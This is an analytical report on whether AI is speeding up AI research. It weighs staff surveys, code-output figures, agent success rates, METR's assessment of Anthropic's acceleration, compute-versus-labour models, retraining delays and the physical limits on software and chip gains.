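The most widely discussed estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. The company still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

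OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These answers imply much smaller gains than Anthropic's poll. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, adding agents is like having about 1.7 times as many staff, which is worth less than having the same staff work 1.7 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponents for labour and compute, the compute answer implies a speed-up of only about 1.3.

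The question was also hypothetical, and researchers may dislike the idea of losing colleagues. If they assumed they could fall back on older agents, their answers reflect only the newest agents' advantage over older ones. Even so, it is hard to see why someone whose output had really quadrupled would refuse to give up half the team.

### What eight times as much code implies

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but someone still has to judge what the output is worth. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

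Kwa argues that an eightfold increase in code nevertheless points to a labour speed-up above 2. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, eight times as much code makes researchers 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive.

Nobody knows the true elasticity of substitution between code and other work, but it barely affects the result in Kwa's results because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it once it becomes easy to produce. To merge eight times as much, they must then be far more than eight times as fast at coding, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, so a smaller gain per hour explains the same output.

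| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied gain in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters more. Kwa uses 50%, roughly the median of the figures people told him seemed reasonable. If the true share was a third, the speed-up at an elasticity of 1 is exactly 2, and if it was a quarter, about 1.7. The speed-up also drops, to between 2.3 and 2.7, if AI helps much more with unimportant code than with important code.

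The more serious objections concern how useful the extra code is. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a central value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives a speed-up of about 1.8 to 2.1.

Researchers may also produce code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. Some people may write more code simply because it has become more fun. An earlier post from Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader objected that this would mean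 the quality of committed code had fallen a lot, which doesn't quite follow, because well-written code can still be unnecessary.

Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, and he doubts that the newer models write much wordier code. This answers the objection about length well, but it doesn't show that the extra code is useful. When code is easier to produce, people probably also produce more code of little value.

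Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds a labour speed-up of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush estimates that real output has risen only about 2.5-fold, assuming that AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same function and that about half the code has very little value. Kwa's formula then gives a speed-up of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5, and he points out that AI probably helps with other work too. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, his basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

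### How often agents finish a task

AI companies can also check how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. For tasks expected to take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs models for users.

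According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. The figures understate the progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, but overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well.

An agent's success rate doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up researchers, because people still have to explain the task, check the result and deal with failures. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. The researcher saves two hours and 40 minutes if the agent succeeds, but loses 20 minutes if it fails and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand.

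| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2 hours 39 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 1 hour 57 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 79% | 58 minutes | 3.1 times |
| 100% | 20 minutes | 9 times |

In this example, doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% saves the researcher about 40 minutes. Most of the speed-up comes as the agent's last failures disappear, so steady progress in reliability could produce a sudden jump in productivity. The example overstates the time lost to partial failures, though, because a short hint can often get an agent back on track.

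Anthropic reports a higher success rate, 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because the companies classify tasks differently and a Claude model judged Anthropic's sessions. In one session, Claude found why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. Such cases show how large the gain on a single task can be, but success rates don't measure how much of a researcher's work consists of tasks like these.

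### What a fourfold speed-up would mean

Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff four times as productive by his definition. He guessed, with low confidence, that the labour speed-up was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He also thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

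He then converts the labour speed-up into an overall speed-up. With his labour exponent of 0.55, a fourfold labour speed-up makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the table applies all three to the competing estimates.

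| Labour speed-up | Overall, exponent 0.3 | Overall, exponent 0.55 | Overall, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace through productivity gains would take an uplift about ten times the one it observed, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt thinks about 5-fold would be enough, and he understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require around 8-fold. In his formula, a 40-fold speed-up would double the pace only if labour's exponent were about 0.25, slightly below the range he finds plausible. Anthropic may instead have meant that its survey measures impressions, which don't correspond to a labour speed-up. Greenblatt wants the company to clarify which it meant and to publish its survey questions.

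If he came to believe in a true fourfold speed-up, his median estimate for AI that can automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his estimate for AI that matches people at AI research from five years to about 2.5. Almost all of that change would come from concluding that today's AI is already closer to these AGI-related milestones than he had thought, and only a small part from expecting faster progress.

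## Whether whole laboratories are now advancing faster

Researchers can get much more done without their company's models improving any faster, because experiments still have to wait for chips and many produce nothing useful. To check whether AI is making the models improve faster, an outsider has to compare successive versions, including unreleased ones, and rule out other explanations for any speedup. METR tried to do this at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026.

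### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR researchers put in the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that they also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

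*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that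 the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

The conclusion is still worth taking seriously for two reasons. First, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so the hidden evidence apparently changed their minds. Second, Anthropic's own figures pointed the same way. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of that version's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

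### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's model reports was about 1.7. Mowshowitz attributes the increase to newer models that Anthropic has not released.

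The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. An index of this kind also estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same test results. Once models solve nearly everything on most benchmarks, the newest scores depend on a few hard ones and on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The problem is getting worse as Anthropic's benchmarks become increasingly saturated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

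The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A single large jump could also look like a faster trend. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* converted Claude Mythos Preview's gain over its predecessor into almost three doublings of the time horizon in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. An unusually large training run could produce a jump like that once without lastingly changing the pace. Later models stayed on the steeper line, which makes a one-time jump alone a less likely explanation. But the forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data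 quite well. In that case, part of last year's gain won't repeat, and the continuing speed-up is closer to 1.6 times than to 2.

### How much of it AI caused

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the question. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

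The forum user nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's recent speed-up may have come from reasoning training, which had helped OpenAI a year earlier, rather than from coding agents. In 2024 OpenAI began training models to reason at length using large-scale reinforcement learning, and its scores on the public Epoch index started to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough at the time.

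This theory fits the public data about as well as METR's does. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, but that isn't evidence against the theory, because OpenAI's lasted too. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so readers have to decide how much to trust its judgement. Future data could distinguish the two explanations. If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's new line should stay straight. If AI agents are the cause and they keep improving, the line should keep getting steeper, and other companies with good agents should see a second acceleration.

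METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, and chips already on order could meet the need over such a short period.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of a whole laboratory, it must have sped up its researchers' work by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. She estimates this labour speed-up in three steps.

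The first step is to separate software from chips. Training compute did not grow any faster, so better algorithms have to account for the whole increase in pace. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to supply two-thirds of the growth in effective compute and training compute one-third. For total growth to double, efficiency has to supply five-thirds of the old total, so software has to improve 2.5 times as fast. If the original split was half and half, software has to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

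The second step is to calculate the labour speed-up from the software speed-up. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research effort then grows with the square root of labour, so a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that moves faster also uses up the easy improvements faster. Its human staff keeps growing at about the old rate, so AI has to add more labour every month to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the speed-up has to be about 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 in informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence.

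The growth equation shows how much depends on the third step. The table assumes that returns to research are 2, that efficiency previously tripled each year, and that experiment compute stays on its old trend. Its first column covers METR's plausible range and includes dprkay's slope.

| Overall pace | Software pace needed | Labour speed-up at first | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
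| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 | 11 | 32 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 | 48 | 430 |

Cotra's figure of 10 is consistent with AI having doubled the pace about four months ago. To have kept the pace doubled for a full year, AI alone would have to make researchers 32 times as fast, or about 170 times if the returns to research are 1. Even the staff's estimates are far below that. So unless the returns are very high, AI probably became the main cause only recently, as METR believes, or the overall speed-up is smaller than 2, or some other input also grew.

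Even the lower figures are large compared with earlier estimates. Ryan Greenblatt had guessed that Mythos Preview sped up labour by a factor of about 1.55, and he thought a factor of about 5 would be needed to double the overall pace. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

Cotra's inference also bears on the dispute over compute bottlenecks. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 11 times the initial labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double the pace. If extra labour did double Anthropic's progress, the strictest version of the bottleneck argument is wrong.

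She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Evidence that the acceleration happened would not by itself show that it compounds.

### Whether Anthropic also added research compute

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its old trend. Karthik Tadepalli thinks this is unrealistic, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that faster growth in experiment compute would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

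He borrows the exponents that Greenblatt used for Redwood Research, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. A company that spends its money well adds research compute until one more chip is worth only what it costs. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the price of chips stays the same, the company reaches that point with K times as much compute. Software progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45. On a logarithmic scale, AI contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

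The table applies the same model to intermediate cases, assuming that software progress is 2.5 times as fast and that other causes explain 20% of the increase in every case.

| Research compute, against its old trend | Labour speed-up needed | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.8 | 80% |
| 1.5 times | 2.7 | 60% |
| 2.1 times | 2.1 | 44% |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 26% |

The top row reproduces METR's 80%, and the third row is Tadepalli's case. AI's share falls below half once research compute reaches about 1.8 times its old trend. Tadepalli and Cotra therefore disagree about how research compute compares with its old trend, a figure that Anthropic knows but has not published.

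METR's interviews partly fit Tadepalli's account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who was no longer held back by code, only by "ideas & compute". Tadepalli's explanation for why METR expected no serious shortage of experiment compute over the next year is that Anthropic can keep adding it.

The weak point is the assumption that extra chips always cost the same. A company has to buy them or divert them from training and customers, and both options get more expensive as it adds more chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI would account for 80% of the combined gain from labour and compute only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. AI could also reach that share if Anthropic had been slow to adjust, but the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment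 after a full year, which he finds implausible.

A full adjustment, to 2.1 times the old trend, would still have required research compute to grow more than sixfold in a single year if it was already growing about threefold a year. Moving chips from customers to research could have supplied only part of that, since even OpenAI could at most have doubled its research compute that way in 2025. Research compute seems likely to have risen above trend, but it may well have been closer to 1.5 times the trend, in which case AI would still account for more than half of the acceleration.

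Part of the disagreement may be about whether to credit AI with the effects of extra research compute. Tadepalli suggests that METR did so because Anthropic had a reason to buy that compute only once AI had made its researchers more productive. This is a sensible way to estimate whether progress would have sped up without AI, but the wrong way to judge a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. In the case Tadepalli considers, AI labour alone would have made software progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

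### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

A month before METR's assessment appeared, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

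In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. Something may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, but both could also be true, because an index can stay steady despite a large contribution from AI if ideas are getting harder to find.

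METR researchers calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured on the company's own code, has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Under standard scaling laws, the decline would slow, because each doubling of training compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

A sevenfold change in the loss does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. From 2024 to early 2026 the loss barely changed, yet OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index rose about twice as fast as before because of reasoning training. The two measures track different stages of training, and either can speed up without the other. The recent drop in the loss may also reflect the backlog that gw suspects. OpenAI did not attribute the drop mainly to AI. In its post, the company described an "avalanche" of AI-driven advances in pretraining as a future possibility, perhaps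 as soon as 2027.

Still, OpenAI's record is relevant to nostalgebraist's theory that each company speeds up only once. OpenAI has already had its speed-up from reasoning training, so a second one would need another cause, such as AI agents or the end of the backlog. If OpenAI's benchmark scores also start to rise faster over the coming year, the theory will look much weaker.

Companies could differ for other reasons. One may adopt a new training method a year before another. Some give their researchers stronger unreleased models, or let agents do more of the work without supervision. Faster revenue growth also lets a company buy more compute, and Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

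Todd's figures also show how an industry can appear to accelerate when none of its companies does. The combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because the fastest-growing company made up more of the total each year. The frontier of AI capabilities can speed up in the same way when a company that is improving faster overtakes the leader, even if neither company's pace has changed for years.

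### Public contests and discoveries

Public records avoid the problem of redaction. The NanoGPT speedrun fixes both the hardware and the standard the model has to reach, so bigger training runs can't explain a new record. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) classifies the contributions by whether people or agents made them.

We need to compare the number of ideas from agents with how quickly the records improve. Suppose that ten human ideas halve the training time in one year, and that ten human ideas and ten from agents halve it again in the next. Agents then supplied half of the second year's ideas, but progress was no faster, either because ideas had become harder to find or because the agents' ideas were worth less. Changes in the number of human participants can also affect the pace. A contest on a small model leaves out methods that help only at larger scale.

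*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) looks instead at how often people find new results in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and whether language models have raised the rate. People value discoveries for their own sake, so a company can't produce them by tuning a model to a benchmark. But a faster rate would show that today's models are useful, not that the next models are arriving sooner. Counting discoveries also treats a minor software flaw and a famous theorem alike unless someone weights them by importance. The study dates from August, before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and most of the period in which METR thinks AI was the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

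### Faster scores and the distance to AGI

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right, and METR calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. If AGI also depends on abilities that the benchmarks do not measure, scores rising twice as fast would not halve the time left until AGI.

Comparing two periods also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of general improvement in both. That may no longer hold, because AI is best at research whose results are easy to score. As agents take over more of the work, a laboratory's progress could shift towards whatever its benchmarks measure. A point gained in 2026 would then reflect less general improvement than a point gained in 2024, and the index would overstate acceleration. The index could also understate acceleration, because saturated benchmarks can hide real gains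 at the top and existing tests capture the hardest research tasks least well.

This problem has less effect on METR's evidence about the research itself. At the end of October, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. The acceleration at Anthropic, whatever its exact size, has so far come mostly from people working with AI, so it is weak evidence of how fast progress would be once AI did all of the research.

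## Chips, training time and the room left for software gains

Even if AI did all of a company's research, the company would still have to wait for training runs to finish and new chips to arrive. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops with very different delays. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and the ways people run models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and engineering work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

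### How long each loop takes

Some software improvements take effect almost immediately. When OpenAI was testing its first chip, Jalapeño, better code more than doubled the chip's output at some settings in under two weeks, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). A new pretraining recipe takes longer because the company has to train a new model with it.

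Designing a chip usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in chip design. OpenAI (2026) reports that its Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Shan and colleagues put the time at about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI started hiring the team. Tape-out was in November 2025, but most of the chips are not due until the end of 2027.

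Building a new factory takes longest. SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that construction takes two to three years, that raising output takes another one to two, and that there are "no shortcuts". Expanding an existing site may be quicker. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra factory in Tainan that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*.

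| Improvement | Time until it has its full effect |
|---|---|
| Better code for running a model | Days to weeks |
| New pretraining recipe | About three months for the training run |
| New chip | 9 to 24 months of design, then about two years |
| New chip factory | Three to five years |

If AI took over all research at the start of 2027 and companies immediately ordered more chip factories, those factories would reach full output between 2030 and 2032. The chip production loop therefore can't do much to bring AGI forward if AGI is three years away, but it could matter a great deal if AGI is fifteen years away.

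### What AI already does in chip design

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip-design software, now offer AI agents. Downing notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) that the companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that the agents still depend on older tools.

The most specific gains reported are for the Jalapeño chip. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had shrunk the chip's matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10%, and another type of processing unit by 8%. These gains are modest, since even if the whole chip had shrunk by 10%, the same area of silicon would do only about 11% more work. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, software improvements provide the same increase in five weeks.

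Designing chips faster could matter more than making circuits smaller, but nobody has published how much AI sped up Jalapeño's design. OpenAI says its models accelerated parts of the work, and it also credits the expertise of its partner Broadcom and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers. Shan and colleagues also mention heavy spending and an unusually strong team.

Faster design also shortens only part of the wait for a new chip. If AI cut the design phase from 21 months to nine and the remaining steps still took two years, the total would fall from 45 months to 33. AI could speed up some of those steps, such as testing and writing software for the chip, but not the manufacturing.

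Jalapeño is also not designed to train models (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). It could still help research by running more AI agents and freeing other chips for experiments.

### When a training run is out of date before it ends

Suppose that automated research doubles algorithmic efficiency every month. A company that starts a three-month training run with the best available recipe will finish it with a recipe that is eight times less efficient than the newest one. It might do better to wait and then train for a shorter time. If the chips and the deadline are fixed, and the recipe can't change during the run, the effective compute that goes into the model is proportional to

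T × 2^(−T/d)

where T is the length of the run and d is the time efficiency takes to double. The best length is d / ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. With monthly doubling, that is about six weeks. A six-week run then gives about 40% more effective compute than a three-month run, even though it uses the chips for only half as long. If efficiency only triples each year, the best length is about 11 months, so a three-month run is in no danger of lasting too long.

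Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow such an explosion. Its central assumption is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training runs then have to become half as long to keep up. One more doubling of efficiency makes this possible, because training an equally capable model then needs half the compute. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

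The delay is larger in the most extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would mean that two doublings were needed. The estimate also assumes that companies can spread a training run over enough chips to shorten it. If they can't, the delay could be much longer.

The 20% figure also assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Forethought models a sudden change too, in which full automation arrives while runs still last 30 or 100 days and algorithms are improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the model. In reality, they would reach some limit instead.

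| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Runs initially last 30 days | Runs initially last 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs already take a month or less, or companies find large gains that don't require retraining, such as better tools or cheaper ways to run the model.

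Updating an existing model instead of training a new one doesn't remove the delay. These calculations already assume that the company keeps training its existing model, with half its compute going to that and half to research. Halving the compute for research would by itself roughly double the time. The new training also adds little at first compared with the 100 days of training already done. And some improvements, such as a new architecture, may not work with an existing model.

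Davidson and Houlden found that retraining hardly changed their simulation's results. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. However, they used the gradual version of the argument, so this result doesn't cover a sudden jump to full automation.

The delay affects how sudden an explosion would be more than whether automation brings AGI closer. If AGI would otherwise take five years, an acceleration that lasts 16 months instead of five months would still save years.

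### How much better software could get

Davidson and Houlden estimate, based on a comparison with human learning, that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI research is fully automated. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and they assume that training the first automated researcher takes 10^28. Because both figures are uncertain, matching human efficiency accounts for two to six of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

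They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than a person's.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better explanations and examples | 3 to 300 times |
| No physical constraints on the brain's wiring | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
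| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Faster communication than language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap.

The first row contributes most of the uncertainty. Under a common rule for language models, training should use about 20 pieces of text for each parameter, or adjustable number in the network. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections but, by Davidson and Houlden's count, takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, or one a second. If this rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on more data could match a person with tens of thousands of times less computation. But the rule may not apply to brains, and a person's eyes alone take in far more than one data point a second.

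The comparison also leaves out evolution, which prepared the brain to learn before any individual was born. AI researchers may need many experiments to find an equally good starting point. But Davidson and Houlden note that the brain's learning algorithm must fit in the human genome, which holds at most about a billion bits, so AI could use much more complicated algorithms.

Davidson and colleagues earlier estimated the room for improvement at about 13 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 17. They used the same kind of comparison, so their estimate doesn't independently confirm the later figure. The largest historical gain that Davidson and Houlden cite is two orders of magnitude in three years, for matching GPT-2. Even their lowest estimate of the room for improvement is ten thousand times larger than that.

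### Why a distant limit does not mean fast progress

The distance to the limit determines how far software can improve, but not how quickly. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, improving it by 11 orders of magnitude would take about 23 years.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, returns to research also fall steadily as software improves and reach zero at the limit. With their median starting value of 1.2, returns stay above the threshold of 1 for only the first sixth of the distance to that limit. The table shows how many orders of magnitude software improves before progress starts to slow.

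| Returns at the start | Limit 6 orders of magnitude away | 11 away | 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

If the returns start at 0.8, progress slows from the beginning, no matter how far away the limit is. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption about falling returns could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit because further gains need enormous experiments, or they might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

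Better data could also become harder to get. Companies now rely on human experts and human-made examples, but an AI that is better than people at everything would have to produce its own training material. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

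Limits on software gains are unlikely to determine when AGI arrives. By definition, the first fully automated researcher can already do a large part of human cognitive work, and even six orders of magnitude of software gains equal about six years of total AI progress at the recent rate. The limits matter more for how far AI could exceed human ability.

Hardware has room to improve too. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. The physical limit on the energy needed to erase information would allow an efficiency improvement of about six orders of magnitude. Producing more chips could add another five orders of magnitude before the chips used up the solar energy available on Earth. These gains would take much longer than software improvements.

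### The outlook for chips, power and money

The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. The world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly, at 3.3-fold a year. The two rates can't both continue indefinitely, because the largest training runs would need a bigger share of the world's chips each year.

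TSMC's total manufacturing capacity has historically grown by only about 4–9% a year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reporting from the company's October earnings call). AI computing capacity has been able to grow much faster because each new generation of chips was more powerful and because AI chips took production capacity from other products. But AI chips can take only so much capacity from other products. If they already used a fifth of advanced production, giving them all of it would raise their output only fivefold.

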